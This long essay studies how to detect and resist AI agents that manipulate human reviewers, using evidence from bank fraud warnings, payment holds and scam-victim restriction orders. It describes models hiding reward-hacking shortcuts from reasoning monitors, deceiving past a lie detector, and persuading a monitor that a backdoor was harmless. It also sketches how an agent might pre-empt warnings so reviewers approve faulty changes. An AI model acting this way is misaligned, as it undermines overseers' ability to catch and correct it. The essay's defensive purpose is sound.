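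Even at 88.3%, the detector would have a false alarm rate of about 20% when set to catch 80% of the manipulative replies, assuming its scores follow normal curves. In the example of 10,000 reviews, that would mean about 2,000 false alarms for 8 correct alerts. The detector would be useless on plain facts. People did little better on a sample of covert pushes, where two annotators were right 56% and 66% of the time. A detector trained on covert pushes scored 95.5% on them, so the software could learn to recognise the style from examples.

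As in the booking experiment, training an AI against a detector can push it toward behavior the detector misses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related effect at Google, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, or reward hacking, means earning a good score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

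A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have caught about 89% of all shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. Someone who looked only at the number of mentions would have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

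This is only an analogy for detecting steered overseers. The run was small and produced no released model, and the model was taking shortcuts on tasks, not persuading anyone. Training could also change the signal directly in that run, because the model wrote the reasoning itself, whereas a model can change a reviewer's behaviour only through what it tells them. Still, although nobody seems to have run the experiment, a model that lost reward whenever a reviewer skipped the tests might learn to recommend running them and to describe the one important failure as a known glitch, which would leave the reviewer's log looking perfect.

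Penalties don't always have this result. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reviews studies of when penalties remove bad behaviour and when they conceal it. In one study, researchers penalised models for answers that a lie detector had flagged. With a less accurate detector, the models learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their answers. With a more accurate one, or with tighter limits on how far training could change the model, they answered honestly. In another study, a classifier was used to penalise taking shortcuts rather than talking about them, and the shortcuts stopped. Those shortcuts were blatant, so the classifier rarely missed them. Current detectors of manipulation miss whole styles of it, so by that standard they are a poor choice for training.

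The review also describes a model that could get past either of two monitors alone, sometimes by writing reasoning that persuaded the monitor a blatant backdoor was harmless. That reasoning no longer helped against both monitors together. So using several detectors in training may make evasion harder, as long as the same argument doesn't fool them all.

A company that wants its alerts to stay informative should keep at least one signal out of training altogether. It also has to be careful when choosing between models, because if it tests ten versions of an agent, the one that sets off the fewest alerts may be the best behaved or the one whose manipulation is hardest to detect. Planted faults can help distinguish these cases. If the chosen version sets off fewer alerts but reviewers miss more planted faults after reading its notes, the detector has probably stopped catching the agent's manipulation.

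## Warnings: when they change behaviour and when they are ignored

A company that suspects an AI agent's note is misleading can also warn the reviewer while they are still deciding. A false alarm takes a few seconds to read, so even a detector that is usually wrong might be worth using this way. But warnings help only if people act on them, and people often ignore them.

A warning prevents a bad approval only if the reviewer sees it, reads it, believes it, decides that it applies to the change under review, and acts on it. If 80% of the reviewers who reach each of these five steps complete it, only about a third of all reviewers act on the warning.

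### Where warnings get lost

People can miss a warning that is on the screen, as many participants in the chatbot advertising experiment seem to have done, or see it and not read it. The Paypers reported that in a survey for Tunic Pay, a company that sells fraud prevention, only 33% of UK adults said they read fraud warnings before paying.

A warning can also fail with someone who has read it. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* describes a Lloyds customer who received a text in August 2019 about a suspicious payment to Airbnb. The text appeared between two genuine messages from the bank. She rang the number it gave, and over the next hour a criminal persuaded her to move almost £33,000 to a "new account". Lloyds had warned her that it would never ask customers to move money to other banks, which was what the caller was asking her to do. She noticed a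 warning when she made the first payment, but the caller quickly talked her out of her concerns.

Other people believe a warning but assume it is meant for somebody else. Patrick Fagan, a consumer psychologist consulted by Which?, attributes this to optimism bias, people's tendency to think they are unlikely to be victims. A reviewer who has never knowingly approved a bad change might dismiss a warning for the same reason.

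### Eight versions of a banking app

A customer who takes a warning seriously still has to stop the payment, and a banking app can make that easy or awkward. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested how much this matters with 8,958 UK adults in a simulated app.

Each participant had to handle an invoice for a new kitchen, a payment for a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One, chosen at random, was a fraud, with clues such as awkward wording or a sender's address that didn't fit. Participants earned money for making genuine payments and lost money for paying the fraudster or cancelling a genuine payment.

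The ordinary version of the app had warnings like those banks already used. The researchers varied three features. Loss messages stressed how much money the customer stood to lose. Exit buttons let the customer cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank. Targeted warnings appeared mainly on payments that a simulated risk check had flagged as suspicious.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
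|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 57% |
| Loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Loss messages and exit buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeted warnings and exit buttons | 4% | 50% |
| All three | 6% | 49% |

Targeting the warnings did not reduce fraud on its own, but combining it with exit buttons cut the share of people who paid the fraudster from 22% to 4%. Many participants seem to have needed an easy way to exit more than they needed another reason to do so.

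The buttons also put people off genuine payments. People using the ordinary app had a d′ (the measure of discernment used earlier for seeded cases) of about 0.9, compared with about 1.1 for those using the version with only exit buttons. So the buttons mostly made people more cautious, without making them much better at telling frauds from genuine payments. Combining the buttons with targeted warnings raised d′ to about 1.8. Some of that gain must have come from the simulated risk check, which, unlike real detectors, apparently never missed a fraud.

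The loss messages cut fraudulent laptop payments from 33% to 25% but had no measurable effect on payments of the fake tax bill. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people facing a tax demand feared legal trouble more than losing money.

These results probably overstate how well the warnings would work in real life. In the ordinary version, 89% of participants said they had read the text and warnings, far more than the 33% in the Tunic Pay survey. Participants knew that some payments might be fraudulent, and they were so wary that even with the ordinary app they turned down 43% of the genuine ones. They also had no fraudster on the phone to explain the warning away.

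A code review tool could adapt the exit buttons by putting "send to a colleague" beside "approve". A reviewer with a vague doubt could then act on it without justifying a rejection. Reviewers would probably send on many sound changes too.

### What is known from real payments

Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, recommends fewer, better-placed warnings. It argues that warnings about routine payments cause fatigue, and that some people are already committed to a purchase by the time they pay. A warning might therefore work better on the marketplace where they find the item than in the banking app. James Roberts, who leads Commonwealth Bank's work on fraud and scams, similarly says in the bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* that the deception has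 already succeeded by the time of the payment.

The evidence behind this advice is thin. Axiom Economics acknowledges that there is relatively little research on whether such measures work outside experiments. It says that fatigue "could also be present" in payments because researchers have found it in other settings, and its support for targeting comes largely from the simulated app. Akesson and colleagues explain that a live trial is hard because fraud is rare and often goes undetected, so a bank might need many millions of payments. The Central Bank of Ireland registered a trial of tips and warnings in a payment app in December 2024 (*Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, 2024).

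Over two months, customers of the Australian bank NAB abandoned payments worth $48.5 million after seeing scam alerts, according to the bank's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). Some of those payments were presumably genuine, and some customers may have paid later by another route. If 1% of the payments NAB warned about were frauds, and customers reacted to the alerts as people did to the exit buttons in the simulated app, fewer than one in 100 of the payments abandoned because of the alerts would have been frauds. NAB's alerts may be much better targeted than that, but the total doesn't show how many of the abandoned payments were frauds.

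#### Letters to people who have already paid

The best field trial tested warnings sent by post. US postal inspectors intercept payments that people mail to known fraudsters, typically to claim a bogus prize, and later return them to the senders. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 2,253 of these households into three groups. One group got a letter saying that they had paid a scammer and explaining how to spot the next one. Another got the letter, a brochure and four further mailings, two weeks apart. The control group got their envelopes back without any explanation (Langton and DeLiema, 2025, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*).

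Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted another payment from 28.6% of the control group, 26.2% of those who got one letter and 23.5% of those who got the series. The drop after the series is probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.029; Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*), but the smaller drop after a single letter could easily be. The series stopped about one household in 20 from paying again, at least for a while.

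The result is more convincing because the researchers counted envelopes instead of asking people whether they had learned anything. But they had fewer addresses than the 10,000 they had hoped for, and the last mailing went out only about two and a half months before monitoring ended. Monitoring ended early because the inspectors couldn't fill the contractor job of watching for the envelopes.

More than a quarter of the letters' recipients would have paid another scammer within months, so the letters avoided the low base rate that makes most warnings wrong. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a message saying that a note they relied on last week had left out a failed test. Repeating the message might help, since the single letter did so little.

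### Warning people while an AI steers them

The AI Watchdog trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues comes closer to oversight, because the warnings were about the AI that participants were talking to. The 150 participants, all in the US, planned a week in Paris and then researched a work presentation on social media, with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had scripted 10 of its 28 replies to include a manipulative tactic, and each of those replies led to a decision. In one, the chatbot warmly described a hotel as "a boutique gem" but described a cheaper, better-rated hotel nearby in a single flat sentence.

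A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked every exchange for five tactics: flattery, brand bias, claims to human experience, unrequested changes of subject, and harmful suggestions. A cartoon dog sat beside the chat. In two of the five groups, when the model detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked the participant to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning with a click, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

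Two more groups had no warnings during the chat but read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand. One of these groups also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The control group had no help. Everyone could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed the steered recommendations | Manipulative messages flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
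| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect on what people did, an 18-point drop. The effect was particularly large for the hotel choice, where 50% of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning. No group flagged significantly more messages than the control group, and the median participant in every group flagged none.

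#### Why a compulsory reply didn't help

Cognitive forcing means making someone stop and respond, or commit to their own judgement, before they can accept a recommendation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected it to strengthen the warning. They cite earlier research in which it reduced overreliance on AI in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. However, three versions of it failed in a study of psychiatric risk assessments.

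The researchers suggest that typing a reply may have distracted people from the message or led them to rationalise a choice they had already made, but they measured neither effect. The exercise was also weak because people could type anything, including "ok". The trial didn't test a different kind of cognitive forcing, in which reviewers record their own verdict before reading the agent's note.

The trial had 30 people in each group, too few to rank the methods. The published figures imply that the dismissible warning's true effect was probably between 8 and 28 points. The compulsory reply's effect may have been anywhere from zero to about 18 points, and the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. The effect of the briefings narrowly missed statistical significance. These results don't show that briefings and compulsory replies are ineffective.

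Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people followed steered recommendations, but not how often they accepted the chatbot's harmless ones, which a company would also want to know. The dog may have made people better at resisting manipulation, or just less willing to take any advice.

#### Changed behaviour without awareness

The flags alone are weak evidence that people failed to notice the manipulation, because someone whose screen already shows a barking dog has little reason to click a flag as well. But participants also rated afterwards how present manipulative tactics had been, from 1 ("very absent") to 7 ("very present"). Those who got the dismissible warning gave an average of 3.1, no higher than the control group's 3.5. They had received about 13 alerts each, and the alerts had changed their behaviour, but they still didn't report much manipulation.

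The gap is clearest for flattery. Across all five groups, participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions in them. Many of those suggestions may have been good, so the 77% doesn't measure harm. But messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences had the highest flagging rate, 14%, and participants still followed 73% of the suggestions in those messages.

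A company that asked its reviewers about manipulation would therefore have missed both the steering and the benefit of the warnings, which it can find only by comparing decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also caution that a monitor that changes decisions without people realising could itself be used to steer them, so they recommend independent audits of the monitor as well as of the AI. A warning that points the reviewer to evidence they can check is also safer than one that only makes them uneasy.

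### Why warnings stop working

The trial lasted 30 to 40 minutes, too short to show what happens when people see warnings every day. Habituation, which may make code reviewers less careful over time, can also make people stop responding to warnings. The simulated banking app showed a hint of this. When the fraud was the first of the three payments, loss messages reduced the share of people who paid it from 27% to 19%. When it was the third, 18% paid with or without the messages. This drop in the messages' effect is close to what chance could produce, and people had become more careful by then anyway. The version with targeted warnings and exit buttons showed no such drop, with 5% paying the fraudster when the fraud came first and 1% when it came third.

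False alarms probably speed up habituation. Measured against the script, the AI Watchdog model caught about 87% of the manipulative messages that participants with the dismissible warning received, and raised a false alarm on about 23% of the others. Most alerts were right because more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. If only one in 100 had been, about 4% of the alerts would have been right. A reviewer who read 20 notes a day would then get four or five false warnings, and would have good reason to stop reading the warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to warnings more slowly if their appearance varies, but varying it won't help much if the warnings are nearly always wrong.

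People also disregard warnings that interrupt a task. In a brain-imaging study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, a message shown during a task competed with it for attention, and people ignored the message far less often when it came at a quieter moment. Time pressure probably makes this worse. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), urgency was the cue most strongly associated with paying the scammer. A review tool could show its warning when the reviewer finishes a file or clicks "approve", rather than halfway through a function.

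Three behavioural researchers at Huddersfield Business School told Which? that warnings without specific instructions are highly unlikely to influence anyone. A vague warning such as "This note may be misleading" gives people nothing to do. A warning that reads "The note reports 40 passing login tests, but two of them failed", with a button that opens the two failures, is much harder to dismiss.

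But a specific warning has to be about the right danger. Some banks ask customers what a payment is for and choose the warning to match. A fraudster who coaches a customer to select "paying a friend" therefore controls which warning the customer sees. A company can avoid this problem when warning reviewers about an AI agent by basing the warnings on test logs and other records rather than on what the reviewer or the agent reports.

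#### When the manipulator expects the warning

Nobody in these experiments argued against the warnings. The fraudulent payments were documents, and the AI Watchdog chatbot had no instructions to discuss the dog. The Lloyds customer's experience shows what a live manipulator can do. A manipulator who correctly predicts a warning can even become more believable, as happened with the scam victim who thought the caller controlled her account.

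An AI agent could do the same thing. For example, it might mention in its note that the monitor tends to flag changes to the login system and that the team usually ignores those warnings. When the reviewer sees the warning, they might remember this explanation and approve the change. The agent could anticipate the warning without seeing it if reviewers often pasted earlier warnings into the chat and asked about them.

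Hiding the monitor's alerts from the agent would make them harder, but not impossible, for it to predict. Including evidence in the warning that the reviewer can check helps more, because the agent then has to explain away a failed test and not just a suspicion. Trying to explain away a warning can also reveal what the agent is doing, since software can search its notes for any mention of monitors or warnings, which an honest account of a code change seldom needs.

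### Using an ignored warning to shift the blame

Warnings can serve the institution that issues them even when they fail to protect anyone. Under a voluntary code that took effect in the UK in May 2019, participating banks had to give customers "effective warnings" about authorised push payment (APP) fraud and reimburse blameless victims. Customers were not supposed to ignore the warnings. The consumer group Which? later heard from victims who had been refused refunds by their banks purely because they had "ignored" one. Some felt the bank had no interest in how the scam had worked.

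Lloyds refused to reimburse the woman who lost almost £33,000. It argued that she had gone ahead despite specific warnings and hadn't taken "sufficient steps" to check who she was dealing with, but it didn't tell Which? what those steps would have been. Which? wanted banks to prove that their warnings worked before using them as a reason not to pay. TSB, which hadn't signed the code, promised to refund all fraud victims.

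Reimbursement became compulsory in October 2024, up to a limit that Finextra gives as £85,000 a case. A failed warning now usually costs the bank money, so banks have a stronger reason to find out which warnings work.

Employers who use AI could be tempted to do what the banks did. They could add a banner to every agent's note reminding reviewers that AI can be wrong and that they remain responsible. The banner would cost nothing and would probably change reviewers' behaviour very little, but after a bad approval the company could point to it and blame the reviewer. A company that wants to rely on warnings should first show that reviewers who get them catch more planted faults than reviewers who don't.

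### Whether ignoring a warning is a signal

In the simulated app, carrying on after a warning was a sign that the payment was genuine, because people with good reasons for paying often ignored the warnings. Everyone who used the ordinary version saw warnings, and 57% of genuine payments went ahead, compared with 22% of fraudulent ones. If one payment in 100 were fraudulent, fraud would make up only about 0.4% of the payments that went ahead.

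Real victims with a persuasive fraudster on the phone would ignore the warning more often than the participants did. But a reaction that is common among innocent people can't be a strong signal of fraud. Even if every victim ignored the warning, doing so would multiply the odds of fraud by less than two (100% divided by the 57% of innocent people who ignored it).

People may also go ahead after a warning without having been deceived. Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, phoned 72 people, half of them legally blind, with a fake scam that asked them to press 1. Some heard a spoken warning first. Only two people pressed 1, both after a detailed warning, and neither had been deceived. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time to protect more vulnerable people. None of the people who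 heard no warning pressed 1, so the experiment can't show that the warnings prevented anything, although the researchers conclude that the warnings work.

Rarer reactions are more informative. An article in the ABA Banking Journal, an American trade publication, suggests that a bank could require staff to follow a set procedure if a customer seems to be under instruction or refuses to explain a payment. Similar reactions from a reviewer might be approving a change without opening the two failed tests listed in the warning, or answering the warning with text copied from the agent. Both could have innocent explanations. For example, the reviewer might already have known why the tests failed.

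A company can measure how much these reactions reveal by adding warnings to its seeded cases. It would attach misleading notes to some planted faults and honest notes to some sound changes, and show a warning on a random half of each. It could then see whether the warnings help reviewers catch faults, how many sound changes they cause reviewers to reject, and which reactions are more common when the note is misleading. If a reviewer keeps approving planted faults despite specific warnings, the agent may have persuaded them, or they may have stopped reading warnings. Either way, the company needs another check on that reviewer's approvals.

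## Delays, holds and refusals

A warning leaves the decision with someone who may already trust the manipulator. Delaying the decision gives that person time away from the conversation and gives someone else a chance to check the facts. It also allows an invented deadline to pass without disaster.

That check came a few hours too late for Alma Talbot, a 20-year-old student who had agreed to rent a London flat at a 25% discount by paying a year's rent in advance. Her bank let the first £10,000 through and held the second payment, of £9,730, but released it after inspecting her contract. Hours later, the letting agency warned her that her landlord's name didn't match the owner's name in the Land Registry. The case appears in the APPG on Fair Banking's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2025), a report by a cross-party group of British parliamentarians. A law firm that represents scam victims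 supported the report, which may explain why it concentrates on cases that banks handled badly. Holding the second payment for one more day might have saved it. Checking the Land Registry might have saved it too, since that could have revealed that the paperwork was forged.

A delay can also fail because the fraudster stays in touch. UK Finance describes a 76-year-old woman who lost £262,000 in a bitcoin investment scam. Her bank blocked her account several times, but each time she went to the branch and had the block removed, and she kept paying even after the police came. The blocks interrupted her payments but not her contact with the scammer. She realised what had happened only when the scammer stopped communicating. The silence itself may have convinced her, so we can't be sure that cutting off contact earlier would have worked.

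### Name checks and held payments

The mildest measure is a name check that takes seconds. Before a payment leaves, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and reports any mismatch. The largest UK banking groups began introducing this service, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. According to Frontier Economics, their rollout covered about 90% of transactions on the UK's two main bank transfer systems.

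The result of a check has to reach someone who can act on it. In one case presented to the APPG on Fair Banking, an employee in a company's payments department replaced a genuine payee's bank details with her own. Barclays flagged the mismatched names, but its process was to query a mismatch only with the person who had submitted the payment. Over 15 months, she sent herself 118 payments totalling nearly half a million pounds. This was insider theft, not APP fraud, but alerting only the victim of a scam to a mismatch has a similar weakness, because the victim may ask the fraudster to explain it.

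Holding a payment until the customer talks to a member of staff is stronger, because the customer can't skip the conversation and still send the money. In its review of romance fraud, the FCA found cases where this worked. Some investigations that began with a customer's first cryptocurrency payment uncovered a fraudster's influence. In another case, a customer tried to make five fairly small payments to the same new payee in one day, and the firm prevented further losses by holding the last two for manual review.

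Those customers were doing something new, which made them easier to notice. The customer who made 403 payments in a year sent only about £180 at a time on average. The FCA also found that once a firm treats a payee as trusted, it is less likely to flag later payments to them. This helps romance fraudsters, whose victims make an average of 9.7 payments before realising the truth, according to UK Finance. A running total for each payee would be more informative than the size of any single payment. Some firms in the FCA's review also combined clues, such as spending on dating sites and a loan that the customer immediately sent to a money transfer service.

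### Delays of several days

Some deceptions take more than one conversation to undo. In another of UK Finance's cases, a customer refused to go to his branch to discuss an investment, so the bank asked the police to visit him at home. He was hostile to the officer and still wanted to pay. But his wife, who hadn't known about the investment, asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be there. After the second visit, the man recognised the risk and thanked his bank.

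Few cases need a long hold. One payment firm that was willing to hold suspicious payments for as long as necessary resolved 92% of confirmed scams on the day of the alert, and only about 5% after the end of the next day. UK Finance argues that the slow cases matter out of proportion to their number, because they are mostly high-value frauds in which the customer is deeply committed. Investment scams, for example, made up 6% of APP fraud cases in 2021 but 22% of the losses.

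A second firm cancelled any payment it hadn't cleared by the end of the next business day. It resolved 62% of alerts in time. Customers resubmitted the payment in another 8% of cases, and the firm never learned what happened in the remaining 30%. Some of those customers presumably changed their minds, but others may have paid through a different firm, so counting all of them as successes would overstate how well the policy worked.

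The second firm had a legal reason for its deadline. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment* explains that a payment normally has to arrive by the end of the business day after the customer orders it. Most firms that held payments for longer believed they were taking a legal risk.

Since 30 October 2024, the law has allowed a firm to delay a payment for up to four business days if the firm has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective, factual basis for the suspicion. An unusual payment justifies asking questions, but it doesn't automatically justify a delay. The firm should use the time to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police, and the delay should last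 no longer than that takes.

It is unclear how often firms use this power or how many frauds it stops. When an MP asked for both figures, the Treasury replied that it discusses the policy's effectiveness with the FCA but doesn't collect data on it (HM Treasury, *Payments*, 2026).

### Limits on the whole account

Holding one payment doesn't stop a customer from making another. When firms in the FCA's review were seriously concerned, they temporarily stopped customers from adding new payees, capped their daily transfers, or blocked online banking so that customers had to phone to pay anyone.

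Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect on 1 July 2025, goes further by letting the police order banks to restrict the accounts of a person who refuses to believe that they are being defrauded. The government cited cases in support of the law, including that of a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

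To issue an order, the police must have reason to believe that the person will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Introduction of the Protection From Scams Bill* describes an order as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person. An order stops transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing, except for money that the police approve for living costs and other legitimate needs. According to The Nation's *Singapore passes Bill to control scam victims' accounts, covers cheating cases*, an order goes to seven major retail banks by default. The person therefore can't avoid it by switching from one of these banks to another. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months.

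The police have used the law much less than the government predicted. Sun (2025), speaking as minister of state for home affairs in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, expected five to ten orders a month. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 18 in the first year. The police may have persuaded more people than expected without an order, perhaps because they could threaten to issue one, or they may have found few of the people the law was meant for. Sun also told parliament that the police didn't track how many potential victims they had tried to persuade or how often they had succeeded, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

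Of the first 12 orders, nine were still in force as of 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person would pay the scammer, and the other two had run to the legal maximum. Three completed orders are far too few to judge the law by, and these were people whom the police had already failed to convince. The ministry doesn't report whether the two people whose orders expired went on to pay.

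An order might still help someone who never changes their mind. Petir's *A guide to the new Protection from Scams Bill*, published by Singapore's ruling party, suggests that scammers may find it unprofitable to keep pursuing a victim who can't pay them for months. This is plausible, but the government has published no evidence for it. Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to about S$411 million, but the law can't have caused much of that drop because it restricted only 18 people.

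### Refusing the payment or closing the account

Refusal worked for "Mrs M", an 82-year-old in UK Finance's cases who wanted to give a friend £475,000 to buy a house. When her bank refused, she proposed a joint mortgage, and then buying the house herself and letting him live there, but the bank refused both plans. She asked the bank to return the money to the investment bank it had come from so that she could pay from there, but her bank contacted the investment bank, which also refused. Police visited her at home, and with her family's help she finally accepted that it was a scam.

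A refusal can fail if it blocks only one way to pay, as in Richard Mbombo's case, from the APPG on Fair Banking. When Mbombo tried to pay a fake cryptocurrency firm, Halifax refused the payment and locked his account for 24 hours. The fraudsters then gave him a different payee, told him to keep each payment under £5,000 to avoid a security check, and coached him on how to persuade the bank. He sent about £10,000. After the bank froze his account again, he searched for the firm online during a break at work and found complaints from other people.

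The first refusal seems mainly to have led the fraudsters to change their method, while the second led Mbombo to check for himself. One difference is that Mrs M's bank treated each new plan as another attempt at the same payment.

Closing the account is the most forceful step. One firm in the FCA's review did this to a victim only after every other effort had failed and it had considered whether closure would cause further harm. But the customer can then open an account at another bank that doesn't know about the fraud. The FCA found that some victims had moved to other firms, and that fraudsters had told some of them which firm to join. The FCA suggests that a shared register of known victims, such as Cifas's APP Victim Check, could help.

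### Fraud that moves elsewhere

The best evidence on how fraudsters respond to stronger controls comes from Frontier Economics' evaluation, published in July 2026, of the UK rules that made firms reimburse most victims. The evaluation did not cover the power to delay payments, which took effect in the same month as those rules. Firms responded to the rules in many ways besides holding payments. One firm reported losses about 50% below its forecast after it introduced a system for holding and releasing risky payments, but it added new fraud-detection models and warnings at the same time.

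Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rules with the last nine months of 2023 and found that losses to APP fraud through Faster Payments had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The table lists some other changes.

| Outcome | 2023 | After the rules took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent Faster Payments a month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million sent by Faster Payments | £181 | £116 |
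| APP fraud losses on international payments | £21m a year | £60m a year |
| APP fraud losses on payments to crypto exchanges | £59m a year | £153m a year |

The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics argues that the rules caused at least part of the fall, because the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand had the most to lose and improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by 52% to 94%. Some of that could be regression to the mean, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better in the next.

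Fraud also grew where the rules didn't apply. The £39 million rise in international losses equals more than half of the £73 million fall. The evaluation's main total already includes many of the losses through crypto exchanges, which had been growing since before the rules. Most people Frontier Economics consulted believed fraudsters were shifting at least some of their activity to other kinds of payment. Some evidence also suggests that fraudsters were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one. The number of fraudulent payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in lower-value scams.

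Displacement could cancel out most or all of the benefit. The rules cost firms an estimated £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net gain of £17–29 million. If frauds that victims hadn't yet reported fell at the same rate, the gain would rise by £18 million. If the rules also caused the whole rise in international fraud, it would fall by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rules were probably worthwhile, because fraud would have grown without them.

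The banks' own figures look worse. UK Finance put APP fraud losses in 2025 at £576.4 million, up 19% on the year before, Seers reports for Reuters. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays, so many of the losses in the 2025 total probably date from before the rules. But UK Finance objects that the evaluation under-reports romance and investment scams, which victims can take months or years to recognise. Frontier Economics acknowledges that it can't yet judge the effect on these slower scams, and these are the ones for which a long delay should matter most. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult formally on its policies in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

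### The cost to honest customers

Most people seldom have a payment held. Before the 2024 law, UK Finance reported that firms raised alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. If alerts were spread evenly, someone who made 200 payments a year would have one held every 2.5 to 12.5 years, but Frontier Economics found that the extra friction falls mainly on riskier payments and customers, including payments abroad and people who may be vulnerable. Someone who regularly sends money to relatives overseas could have payments stopped far more often than average.

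A delay can also cost money or disrupt a purchase. Under the UK law, a firm must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a penalty for paying a credit card bill late, but not the profit from an investment the customer missed. Some firms told the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. However, Frontier Economics found little evidence of widespread harm, and use of Faster Payments has continued to grow. In a survey for the PSR, UK consumers were willing to accept slightly slower payments in return for safety, but that doesn't mean they would accept a four-day wait for a house deposit.

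Singapore's orders are much more disruptive. Ten of the first 12 people asked the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. An order also restricts joint accounts, so it can affect a spouse who wasn't deceived. The government had wanted to exempt some joint accounts and regular bill payments, but banks said this would be difficult or require major changes to their systems. In March 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs said it had decided not to prioritise more graduated limits.

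#### Whose decision is it?

The deeper objection is that adults have a right to decide how to use their own money, even badly. In a speech to Singapore's parliament, *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Lim (2025) called the orders potentially very intrusive and proposed letting people opt out in advance or name trusted relatives to act instead of the police.

Sun replied that an order is a temporary last resort. If the person still wants to pay when the order reaches its maximum length, it lapses and the responsibility is theirs. She also said the police might not issue an order if, for example, the victim agreed to let a sibling monitor their payments, but that the decision would remain with the police.

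A better reply than the time limit is that stopping the payment may serve the sender's own aims, because someone who sends money to a lover who doesn't exist isn't getting what they chose. That justifies a delay long enough to find out whether the lover exists, but it doesn't justify much if the police are wrong or if the person knows the facts and still wants to pay.

An opt-out that people could use during a scam would be almost worthless, because the fraudster would tell them to use it. Lim's version avoids this because people would decide before anyone had deceived them. Its weakness is that people tend to underestimate their chances of becoming victims. A milder option is to let people opt in to protection in advance. About 589,000 bank customers in Singapore have locked away close to S$49 billion in savings under Money Lock, a voluntary scheme, according to the Singapore Police Force.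 Members of the national pension scheme can also name up to two trusted people who receive copies of important notifications.

Any compulsory scheme also needs a way to correct mistakes. In Singapore, a senior police official approves each restriction order and the Commissioner of Police decides appeals, so the police review their own decisions. *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (He, 2026) asks the government to publish error rates and appeal numbers for a newer set of anti-scam orders. The same figures would be useful for restriction orders.

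### Pausing an overseer's decision

The objection from autonomy is much weaker at work. A reviewer approves code on the company's behalf, so a company that requires a second signature isn't taking away anyone's control over their own life. The objection still applies fully to private users who ask an AI for advice, since a company would need a very good reason to stop them from following it.

Pauses make most sense before someone approves an action that can't be reversed, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). A decision to stop an AI agent should take effect at once. The company can usually restart the agent later, and a compulsory wait would give the agent time to argue against the decision or do more harm.

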